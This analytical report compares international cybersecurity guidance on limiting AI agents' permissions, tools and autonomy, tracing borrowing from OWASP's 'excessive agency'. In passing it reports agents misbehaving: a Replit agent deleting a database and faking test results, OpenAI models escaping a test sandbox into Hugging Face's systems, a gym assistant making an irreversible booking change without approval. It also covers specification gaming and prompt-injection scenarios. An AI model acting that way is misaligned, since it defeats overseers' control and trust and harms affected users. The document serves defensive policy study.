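DSIT planned from the start to turn the Code into an international standard. It submitted the text to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) renumbered the provision on permissions as 5.1.2-6 and kept DSIT's wording. After a three-month approval process, ETSI adopted the document as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also leaves the provision unchanged and still uses "should" for human oversight.

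In the April specification, ETSI listed the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP catalog of threats and controls, among its normative references. Under ETSI's drafting rules, that would make any requirements in the catalog part of the specification. But the same list included OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a Cisco white paper on responsible AI, and ETSI described such references as signposts to related work, so it probably never meant to make them all binding. In the December standard, ETSI moved these documents to the informative references.

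Neither ETSI text mentions excessive agency, the OWASP category. The link to it is in the accompanying guide, TR 104 128. DSIT submitted Sotiropoulos's text as the basis for that guide. A company that reads only the standard will find a rule on permissions and, at the start of the principle, a reference to a different OWASP project.

ETSI has also filled the gap that Sotiropoulos left on conformity. It refers readers to another specification, TS 104 216, for evaluating systems against the standard. Assessors therefore have a published method, although no company has to hire an assessor.

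### What "shall" means, and who could make it compulsory

DSIT adopted "shall" and "should" to match the language of standards bodies. It defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so a company that ignores provision 2.6 cannot properly claim to follow the Code, but it has broken no law. ETSI uses "shall" the same way and forbids "must" in its own provisions. Becoming a European standard therefore gave provision 2.6 wider recognition but no more legal force.

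The deadlines ETSI set in EN 304 223 apply to national standards bodies. These bodies had until 31 March 2026 to announce the standard, and until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies in their countries may now find the text under a national number, but following it is still voluntary.

The UK Parliament could make the provision compulsory by passing a law that refers to the standard, or by giving a regulator the power to require it. When the Code came out, the government was planning an AI law, but a ministerial statement described it as "highly targeted" at the most powerful AI systems. Such a law would not have covered a typical company's purchasing or email agent.

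The European Commission could cite EN 304 223 in the Official Journal (OJ), which would give companies that followed it a presumption of conformity. There is no sign of this so far. ETSI mentions no request from the Commission in the standard's foreword, and Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists "None" under "Directives or regulations" in its entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). One online catalog gives TS 104 223 the status "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)", but this is poor evidence of a citation because the same entry wrongly lists the specification as "Not Published". ETSI also notes that a Developer under the standard can be a provider under the EU AI Act. That helps companies work out their roles, but it does not make following the standard a way to comply with the Act, for which other standards are in preparation.

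Customers can press suppliers to follow the Code and the standard without any new law. Under both documents, an organization that works with an external provider "should" ensure that the provider follows the same text. Sotiropoulos suggests asking cloud and model suppliers for evidence that they do. If a supplier promises this in a contract, the customer can enforce it, but only as a contractual obligation.

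### The German and French paper on zero trust

In August 2025, between ETSI's specification and its standard, the BSI and ANSSI published a joint paper on designing LLM systems according to "zero trust". The NSA and its partners describe zero trust as a mindset that assumes a breach is inevitable or has already happened. For an LLM system, this means designing the surrounding software on the assumption that someone may already have manipulated the model, a similar approach to OWASP's.

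The paper's subtitle, "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", shows that the two agencies had agents in mind. Uniandes, a Colombian university that catalogs AI policy documents, lists the paper's six principles as authentication and authorization, input and output restrictions, sandboxing, monitoring, threat intelligence, and awareness. Authentication mostly protects the system from people, while sandboxing and output restrictions mostly protect other systems from the model.

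ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a web page that summarizes the paper, mainly recommends that developers limit LLM systems' access rights to what is needed, make the systems' decision-making transparent, and keep critical decisions under human supervision. The advice on access rights and supervision corresponds to OWASP's remedies for excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. But the wording is common in security writing, and "critical decisions" is no more precise than OWASP's "high-impact actions", so the grade is "same idea only".

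The paper is not binding, and ANSSI describes its aim as raising awareness among IT professionals. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) mistakenly names France's data protection authority, the CNIL, as the French co-author instead of ANSSI. The CNIL can fine companies for breaking data protection law, so a company misled by the article might give the paper's advice more weight.

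### Verdicts on borrowing and legal force

The grades for borrowing below concern only excessive agency and its three causes.

| Document | What its access limits protect | Borrowing from OWASP | Binding criterion for agents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, November 2023 | Mainly the AI system; one item restricts its actions | Same idea only | No; recommendations |
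| Deploying AI Systems Securely, April 2024 | Mainly the model and its weights | Same idea only | No; advice that readers may adapt |
| UK Code of Practice, January 2025 | Training data (6.3) and other systems (2.6) | Same idea only | No; "shall" applies only to those who claim to follow the Code |
| UK implementation guide, January 2025 | For 2.6, other systems | Named source for permissions and functionality; same idea only for autonomy | No; examples of how to follow the Code |
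| ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | Same as the UK Code | Same idea only | No; voluntary specification |
| German and French zero-trust paper, August 2025 | Both the LLM system and other systems | Same idea only | No; meant to raise awareness |
| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | Same as the UK Code | Same idea only | No; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

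## The joint guidance on AI agents from six cybersecurity agencies, May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership published guidance specifically on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with CISA and NSA in the US and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA, NSA and the UK center had earlier written mainly about protecting AI models from people. The new guidance covers at least as much about how to protect other systems from the agent.

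The six agencies wrote the guidance for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and it covers agents built on LLMs. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls it the first coordinated security guidance from several governments to deal specifically with agents.

### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case.

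The first group is privilege risks. An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do, so the agencies call strict adherence to least privilege "critical". In their example of a confused deputy, an organization has an agent manage procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organization is slow to notice.

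Narrower permissions would have kept the attacker out of every system the agent didn't need. They might not have stopped the payments, because an agent whose job includes approving payments needs permission to approve them. To prevent the payments, the organization would need another control, such as a cap on amounts or a person's signature.

Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work. The agencies describe a customer support agent whose owner adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. The software checks the component's permissions once, at startup, and relies on that result afterward. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore call sensitive account functions and move on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

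Under behavior risks, the agencies discuss agents that act in ways nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid reboots. This is specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may deceive people or behave differently during an evaluation. But their main scenario for this group is largely about permissions. An agent that installs software patches has write access across the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs even though the insider is not in the IT group that has the right to do so. The agent was following an instruction, and OWASP would call the problem excessive permissions, so anyone comparing the two sets of categories has to read the cases as well as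 the headings.

The last two groups, structural and accountability risks, go further beyond excessive agency. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside systems. In the agencies' scenario, several agents pass ambiguous subtasks back and forth until computing resources run short. Some then start inventing results, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that plants instructions in the system. In the accountability scenario, agents jointly but wrongly approve a payment or update a record, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which one caused the error. Each agent works within a limited scope, so least privilege for every agent would not have prevented the problem.

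### The recommended controls

The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices and do not rank them. The limits they recommend apply to an agent's permissions, its tools and its freedom to act without human involvement.

The agencies say organizations should limit an agent's permissions to the minimum its task requires. In an appendix, they add that a developer should limit access to the exact resources, operations and period needed, and use credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them. An attacker who took over the procurement agent between jobs would then have no standing permission to make payments.

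The agencies also want a central service to check identity and authorization at each request. OWASP also recommends this practice, called complete mediation, and it addresses the failure in the customer support example. But a manipulated agent can still do harm with requests it is allowed to make.

The agencies' advice on tools is weaker than OWASP's. In their guidance on managing third-party components, they recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. A tool can qualify for the list if it is secure, even if the agent doesn't need it. OWASP's mail assistant, which only needs to read mail, could therefore use a reputable, fully patched plugin that can also send it. The agencies' advice on minimum permissions could prevent this, but only if the developer applies it to the plugin's login.

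The agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. An organization starts the agent with little access, limits its "action space" (the range of actions it can take) where necessary, and uses continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce its freedom. This is sensible, but it relies on evaluations that the agencies do not trust much. They say gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and that agents may change their behavior during testing. A company could therefore pass every stage and still learn little about how its agent will behave with more access.

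The agencies call for human approval before any high-impact action, and give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions where mistakes could do serious harm. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed, a rule that OWASP's entry on excessive agency lacks. Otherwise, a model fooled by planted text could classify a theft as routine. The agencies leave it to designers to rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so, like OWASP, they set no threshold of their own.

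The agencies accept approval by several agents in place of a person when stakes are moderate, but require both when stakes are high. Approval by other agents may add little if they run on the same model and read the same planted text, and the agencies' own scenarios include agents that trust each other's mistakes. Human review can fail too. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), in a version dated December 2025, lists overwhelming the human reviewer as a separate threat, in which an attacker floods the person with requests until approvals become hasty. The agencies recognize that agents can outpace human monitoring and recommend testing whether an agent can get around human review, but they do not say how many approvals one person can handle properly.

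### What the agencies took from OWASP

The phrase "excessive agency" does not appear in the joint guidance. The word "excessive" appears three times, twice about privileges and once about computing resources.

The agencies do name OWASP for other purposes. For threat modeling, they recommend the taxonomies of OWASP's GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Their list of further resources includes both OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They also criticize the LLM list and MITRE ATLAS for focusing on weaknesses in LLMs, which may cause them to miss some attacks that are unique to agents. They do not mention the agent list in that passage, although OWASP had published it five months earlier to address many such attacks. The agencies may have drafted the passage before the agent list came out, or they may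 have thought the list still left out some of those attacks.

None of these citations supports a particular limit on agents, so the grade depends on wording. The best evidence is the term "privilege compromise", which is also the name of a threat in OWASP's document on agents.

| | OWASP, December 2025 | Joint guidance, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens | An attacker exploits weak management of permissions | An agent gains more access rights than its function needs |
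| Causes | Mismanaged roles, overly permissive configurations, inherited permissions | Misconfigurations, overly broad entitlements, unintended inheritance of roles |
| Needs an attacker? | Yes | No |

The name and the causes closely match OWASP's. The agencies also discuss identity spoofing and impersonation, deceptive behavior, rogue agents and the poisoning of communication between agents, and OWASP has a threat with a similar name for each. Any one match could be a coincidence, since the words are common in security writing, but so many together suggest that the drafters used OWASP's taxonomy or something based on it. The grade for permissions is "shared wording".

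OWASP and the agencies define privilege compromise differently. For OWASP, the threat begins when an attacker exploits bad permissions. The agencies apply the name to the surplus access itself, even before anyone has exploited it. Their examples, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox, fit this reading. The agencies seem to have taken the name from OWASP's work on agents and given it a meaning close to excessive permissions in OWASP's older LLM list. OWASP says that list's entry on excessive agency partly covers privilege compromise.

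The grade for the other two causes of excessive agency is "same idea only". The tool list lacks OWASP's test of whether a tool is needed, and human approval for high-impact actions is common advice.

OWASP also had personal contact with at least one of the agencies. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides from January, Sotiropoulos (2026) says his work for OWASP includes alignment with national cybersecurity agencies, among them the UK's NCSC. He co-leads the agent list and wrote the UK implementation guide, which the joint guidance also lists as a resource. His contact with NCSC makes borrowing more plausible, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular sentence.

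### Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks

The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the agencies say organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering alternatives to agentic AI for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value.

Organizations already use agents well beyond that limit. The agencies write in their first sentence that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense and support "mission-critical capabilities". In one case OWASP collected, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The limit would probably rule out even OWASP's simple mail assistant, because most inboxes contain something sensitive.

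The rest of the guidance is hard to reconcile with a strict ban. Organizations that followed the ban would have few high-stakes actions to approve, yet the agencies give detailed advice on approving them. The agencies also recommend "progressively increasing access and autonomy", and their conclusion tells organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that others may follow. The advice makes more sense as a starting point that lasts until testing and standards improve. But organizations would then need to know when they may move on, and the agencies define neither "low-risk" nor "non-sensitive".

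The agencies urge caution because agents may behave unexpectedly and methods for testing them are immature. Until this changes, they want organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The Replit case supports this advice, and organizations can reasonably accept mistakes that can be undone while they learn how an agent behaves.

Summaries of the guidance emphasized different points. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarized the advice as using agents only where strictly necessary. CISA's announcement (2026) left the low-risk limit out of the recommendations it highlighted. It listed "limiting agent autonomy" and explained this as not giving agents broad or unrestricted access, although OWASP treats autonomy and access separately. An agent with access to a single bank account has narrow access, but it is highly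 autonomous if it can empty that account without asking.

Most commentary was favorable. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* welcomed the guidance's clear line between ordinary AI adoption and systems that act with far more autonomy. Forrester expects organizations outside the guidance's main audience to adopt it, but has an interest in saying so because the same article promotes Forrester's own framework, AEGIS, as a way to put the advice into practice. Forrester also describes the guidance as aimed at high-impact systems, but a reader who took it literally would not use agents in those systems at all.

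Outright critics of the document are hard to find, though Larry Maccherone's objection to approval gates would apply to much of it. The agencies partly address his objection by recommending rollback, anomaly detection and automatic restriction of an agent's permissions when it misbehaves, but they want these in addition to the gates.

### Later statements from the agencies

In late June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint call to action on frontier AI, the most capable models. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their warning that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". The warning was mostly about attackers using AI, but Berger's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (2026) presented the statement as encouragement to adopt AI too.

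Australia's agency wrote about agents again on 24 July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI had asked the models to complete a benchmark of their hacking ability, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

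This incident showed a weakness in limiting agents through the surrounding software. A read-only login or a sealed environment restricts an agent only if the agent can't find a flaw in the software enforcing it, and these models found one. The Directorate recommended overlapping layers of security, along with minimum permissions, isolation, and human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

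The joint guidance was more permissive on low-risk tasks, encouraging organizations to keep adopting AI and to begin with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition issued three days earlier and modified in September, still contains the word "only".

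In August the Australian agency gave individuals even stricter advice, reminding them to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor the agents' actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the reminder followed an incident at a gym. An AI assistant had changed a booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the change.

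Booking a gym class is a low-risk, non-sensitive task, so a rule that sorts tasks by risk would have allowed it. The harm came from what the assistant was able to change while booking. Limits on permissions fit the case better, but the gym's software would have had to enforce them, because the user's own settings could not control what the gym's system allowed.

### "Excessive agency" in Australia's security manual

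OWASP's term finally entered the agencies' vocabulary in September 2026, through a document that received far less attention. The Australian Signals Directorate maintains a security manual made up of numbered controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) includes a new heading, "Excessive agency", with four controls under it:

- ISM-2156 restricts agents to the minimum set of "tools, functions and permissions" that their intended purpose requires.
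- ISM-2157 applies two sets of limits to each tool an agent calls, those of the user and those of the agent's task. The agent may do only what both allow.
- ISM-2158 treats outside content as untrusted and prevents it from changing instructions, permissions or approval requirements.
- ISM-2159 requires central logs of tool calls, external requests and outputs.

The heading uses OWASP's phrase, and ISM-2156 covers both unnecessary functions and unnecessary permissions, as OWASP does. The grade for those two causes is "shared wording" rather than "named source", because the list of changes gives no source for the heading. ISM-2156 also adds a test of need, which the tool list in the joint guidance lacked and which the mail assistant's send function would fail.

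ISM-2157 directly addresses the confused deputy problem. If it had been applied in the agencies' patching scenario, the insider could not have used the agent to delete firewall logs, because the insider had no right to delete them. If the agent's task covered only patches, it could not have deleted the logs for an administrator either.

The manual covers human approval elsewhere, in ISM-2113, which is graded "same idea only". The Directorate used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions, as defined by the organization, for approval. It now recommends that they require approval before "sensitive or high-impact actions". The new version sounds firmer but may be harder to test, because "high-impact" has no definition. An inspector could check the old version against the organization's own list of risky actions.

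The Directorate also adds a recommendation to keep a register of each agent's owner, business purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and accessible data. This makes ISM-2156 easier to test, because an inspector could compare an agent's purpose with its tools and ask why an agent that summarizes email can send it. But the organization still writes the purpose, as under the UK Code, and could write it broadly.

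| OWASP category | Joint guidance, May 2026 | Australian manual, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive agency, by name | Absent | Shared wording |
| Excessive functionality | Same idea only | Shared wording |
| Excessive permissions | Shared wording | Shared wording |
| Excessive autonomy | Same idea only | Same idea only |

### Legal force

The joint guidance is not binding. The agencies address "organisations" in general, "strongly recommend" rather than require, and name no penalty and no one to check compliance. Although they conclude that human oversight and monitoring are "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites", this wording creates no duty. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA And ASDs ACSC Publish Joint Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), treats the contents as recommendations throughout.

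Some of the practices could be tested. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether an agent has write access to its own logs, or whether it can change its own privileges. A legislature or a customer could copy these practices into a statute or contract almost unchanged. The phrase "the minimum required for its task" would need more work before it could be used that way.

In a disclaimer at the end, the agencies say that the material is general and is not legal advice, and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The disclaimer protects the agencies but not a company that follows the advice and still causes harm. The guidance would be nonbinding even without the disclaimer, since the text imposes no duty.

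Australia's manual carries a similar disclaimer, and the Directorate describes every new control as a recommendation. For a private company with no government work, the manual therefore has the same legal force as the joint guidance. But Australia's Department of Home Affairs says government entities must implement the Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets the government's minimum security standards. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, a 2026 advisory under that framework pointed agencies to the Directorate's recommendations. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, a law firm's briefing, refers to requirements to apply the framework or associated manuals, including this one, "as a minimum standard". It advises anyone who handles the government's information to check their controls against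 the framework.

An Australian department that gives an agent more tools than it needs may therefore be breaking a policy it has to follow, and a supplier that does so may be breaching its contract. But ISM-2156 is not a binding criterion by its own text, because the Directorate attaches no legal consequence to ignoring it.

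## Singapore's governance framework and security addendum for AI agents

Singapore wrote guidance on AI agents before the six cybersecurity agencies did. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) released draft guidance on securing agents in October 2025. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the country's digital industries, released a broader framework for organizations that deploy agents.

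Josephine Teo, the digital minister, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to guide enterprises comprehensively on deploying agents responsibly. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), also calls it a world first. CSA's draft was three months older but dealt only with security.

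The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. IMDA advises organizations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Most of the advice that corresponds to OWASP's categories comes under assessing and limiting risks.

### Action-space and autonomy

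IMDA describes how much an agent can do in terms of its action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is how freely the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

An agent can have a small action-space but considerable autonomy, or the reverse. IMDA's example of the first is a software agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change files or reach outside systems. The reverse is true of an agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step. IMDA singles out "computer use" agents, which operate a computer and browser as a person would. Their action-space is especially large because they don't depend on tools that a developer has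 defined one by one.

IMDA's term "action-space" covers what OWASP divides into excessive functionality and excessive permissions. IMDA defines autonomy more broadly than OWASP, which considers only high-impact actions that nobody checks independently. IMDA also includes the freedom to plan, so an agent that works out its own steps has more autonomy than one that follows a fixed procedure, even if nobody approves the actions of either.

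The six agencies also used the term "action space" in their joint guidance, four months after Singapore's launch. This is weak evidence that they borrowed it from Singapore, because researchers in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, have long used it.

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | When a person has to approve |
| --- | --- |
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action |
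| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also step in at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only when something fails or a step is critical, for instance a payment over a preset limit or the deletion of a database |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions afterwards |

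IMDA does not assign tasks to these levels. It recommends approval checkpoints, and its examples include irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. These checkpoints are better understood as suggestions, because IMDA's example of "agent operates, human approves" allows small payments without approval. If applied strictly, they would rule out the two most autonomous levels for any agent that pays bills or sends email.

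### The risk factors

Before deploying an agent, an organization should weigh how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. IMDA lists five factors for each, and access to external systems is on both lists.

| Affects | Factor | What raises the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact | Domain and use case | Little tolerance for error, as in financial transactions |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Personal or confidential data, especially if the agent keeps it between sessions |
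| Impact | Access to external systems | The agent could leak data to them or overload them with requests |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Write access, or a wide range of possible actions |
| Impact | Reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing outsiders |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | The agent defines its own workflow |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Many steps, or steps that need careful analysis |
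| Likelihood | Access to external systems | Exposure to untrusted data and prompt injection |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | Little visibility into the agent or control over it |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Several agents that interact and make decisions |

OWASP's mail assistant does badly on several of these. Its inbox contains private information, anyone can send it planted text, and nobody can reliably recall a sent message. Removing the send function would limit its actions and eliminate the irreversible one, but the assistant would still read whatever an attacker sends.

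IMDA counts autonomy as a cause of failure because it considers an agent with more freedom less predictable. OWASP focuses on how much damage follows once the model has gone wrong. Human approval is hard to classify as only a way to reduce the likelihood of failure, because it can also stop a mistaken decision from causing harm.

IMDA calls its list of factors non-exhaustive and gives them no weights or cutoff. After an organization applies its controls, it decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. An inspector could check whether the organization had considered reversibility, but could not use the list to determine whether its agent was too risky to deploy.

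### Limits on tools, autonomy and area of impact

IMDA recommends that organizations give an agent only the minimum tools and data access its task requires. For example, a coding assistant with curated access to current software documentation may not need a general web search tool. This recommendation is close to OWASP's test for excessive functionality. The joint guidance did not include such a test in its advice on approved tools. IMDA also suggests dividing agents by function, so that one handles IT support, another handles personnel questions, and neither has both sets of tools.

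IMDA recommends giving agents narrow authorizations that expire after a set time or session and cannot pass to another agent. As a "rule of thumb", users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. This addresses the confused deputy problem, as ISM-2157 in Australia's manual does. IMDA admits that current identity systems make such rules hard to apply when an agent serves several people with different rights or creates other agents to do parts of its work.

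IMDA suggests limiting agents' autonomy by making them follow standard operating procedures instead of devising every step themselves. To limit the area of impact, which is how far the damage can spread when an agent malfunctions, IMDA recommends having ways to take a faulty agent offline. It also recommends doing risky work, such as running code, in self-contained environments with limited network and data access.

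IMDA prefers limits that do not depend on the model following instructions. A developer should use access controls that prevent an agent from calling a tool, or that allow only certain calls, such as read requests, rather than a prompt telling the agent not to use it. If steps must happen in a fixed order, the developer should build that order into the workflow. These controls hold up against planted text and are easier to apply consistently than prompts, which tend to vary from user to user.

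A procedure written into a prompt therefore limits autonomy only while the model follows it. IMDA nonetheless counts an agent as less autonomous if someone has "instructed" it to follow a procedure. An organization filling in the risk assessment could then rate an agent as less autonomous because of a restriction that one malicious email might remove. Counting only procedures that the surrounding software enforces would be safer.

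IMDA accepts model-based safeguards in some cases. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms for fixed rules, and a model may detect it better. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

A test by Google and three Singapore government bodies shows why limits outside the model are useful. The testers tried computer use agents on several public sector tasks, including safety testing of other organizations' chatbots. A malicious chatbot could plant instructions in its replies, and the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses when told to. The testers suggested fixes including better prompts and a list of permitted websites. Of these two, only the list would still restrict the agent if it obeyed the chatbot.

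### Keeping human approval meaningful

IMDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much after it has performed reliably, can weaken human approval. It recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear and suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions give written reasons. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should block the action by default.

Organizations should also measure how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long reviewers take to decide. Few rejections or very quick decisions may mean that people are approving actions without looking at them. But a good agent would also produce few rejections, so the numbers are hard to interpret alone. An organization could learn more by inserting deliberately bad requests and counting how many its reviewers catch.

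Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, shows how a company might reduce the number of approval requests. By default it can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. Permanent permission is risky because an approved command can later appear with something harmful attached. Tencent therefore monitors commands and asks for fresh approval when one looks suspicious, so protection depends partly on automated detection.

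### Dayos and its three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, provides the most detailed example of matching autonomy to risk. It replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent that reads each request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic.

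| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms its proposal; no engineer involved |
| 30% | Accounting code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

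A reviewer also audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks. IMDA reports that the switch took 45 days and cut license costs by $121,000 a year. IMDA gives no error rates, so the case does not show how well Dayos's division of work performed.

Some of the classifications are questionable. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, with no lasting damage from mistakes. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back will not recover data the impostor has already copied, and the fortnightly audit may come too late. Asking the user to confirm would not help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. It is also unclear why access requests are in the automated tier while permission changes are off limits, since granting someone access usually means changing their permissions. A company copying this scheme would do better to score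 whether an action can be reversed separately from whether its consequences can.

### OpenClaw and other deployments

In May 2026 IMDA published a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. The case study drew on experiments by CSA, Microsoft, the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab, and GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. OpenClaw launched with few security controls and permissive default settings. IMDA's concerns include weak authentication, exposure of sensitive data, and malicious add-ons.

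IMDA advises against using OpenClaw "as-is" in critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against installing it on a main device that contains sensitive data. It recommends that organizations give the agent its own identity and credentials, restrict who can message it, and enforce approvals in the system itself, because the agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule in its prompt. It also recommends testing the restrictions before deployment by trying forbidden actions.

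This is more permissive than the joint guidance published the same month, under which organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. "As-is" suggests that an organization could use a properly secured version for more serious work. IMDA also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent, so that an attacker who takes over one of them gains less. However, it warns elsewhere that agents working together can misunderstand each other and pass sensitive data to less secure agents.

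GovTech followed a cautious version of this approach. In October 2025 it introduced two coding assistants, which only its own employees could use, and only on lower-risk systems. The assistants had no access to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a process for connecting to approved MCP servers from a sandbox. It later let users opt for sandboxes in which agents could run some commands without asking each time, so a tighter environment partly replaced human approval.

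The clearest limit in the case studies comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can access and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks anything outside those terms. Two inspectors could easily agree on whether the transfer cap works. The payroll case shows that a company can express "least privilege" as a number, though IMDA's general recommendations contain no such figure and could hardly provide one for every organization.

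At least one case fits poorly with IMDA's own advice to keep agents' data access to a minimum. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate work across teams. It adds stricter controls only for an agent that talks to outsiders. IMDA presents this as a sensible distinction between internal and external risk, but an insider or a planted document could still mislead the internal agents, which can read nearly everything.

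### What the footnotes show

IMDA names its sources more fully than the six agencies did. It cites the World Economic Forum for the distinction between action-space and autonomy, and a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University for the levels of human involvement. The paper has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA kept all of them except consultant.

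IMDA mentions OWASP in a footnote on security threats. The accompanying sentence names memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise, which are all categories in OWASP's *Agentic AI* document. For least privilege, however, IMDA cites an article by the professional services firm PwC. It cites Grab for fixed procedures and the consultancy McKinsey for isolated environments.

| Idea | Whom IMDA cites | Grade for borrowing from OWASP |
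| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse and privilege compromise, as threats | OWASP | Named source |
| Minimum tools and data access | PwC | Same idea only |
| Fixed procedures to limit autonomy | Grab | Same idea only |
| Human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, for further examples | Same idea only |

The phrase "excessive agency" does not appear in the framework. IMDA's reading list has several OWASP publications on agents, including the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but not the LLM list that defines excessive agency. Counting references to OWASP would overstate OWASP's influence on the recommended limits.

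The PwC footnote illustrates how practitioners' ideas can reach government guidance. PwC applied least privilege, a decades-old security principle, to agents for business readers, and IMDA then cited the consultancy. The footnote is evidence of what IMDA wanted its readers to consult, not of who had the idea. PwC also gave feedback on the framework and supplied one of its case studies, so companies influenced the text in several ways.

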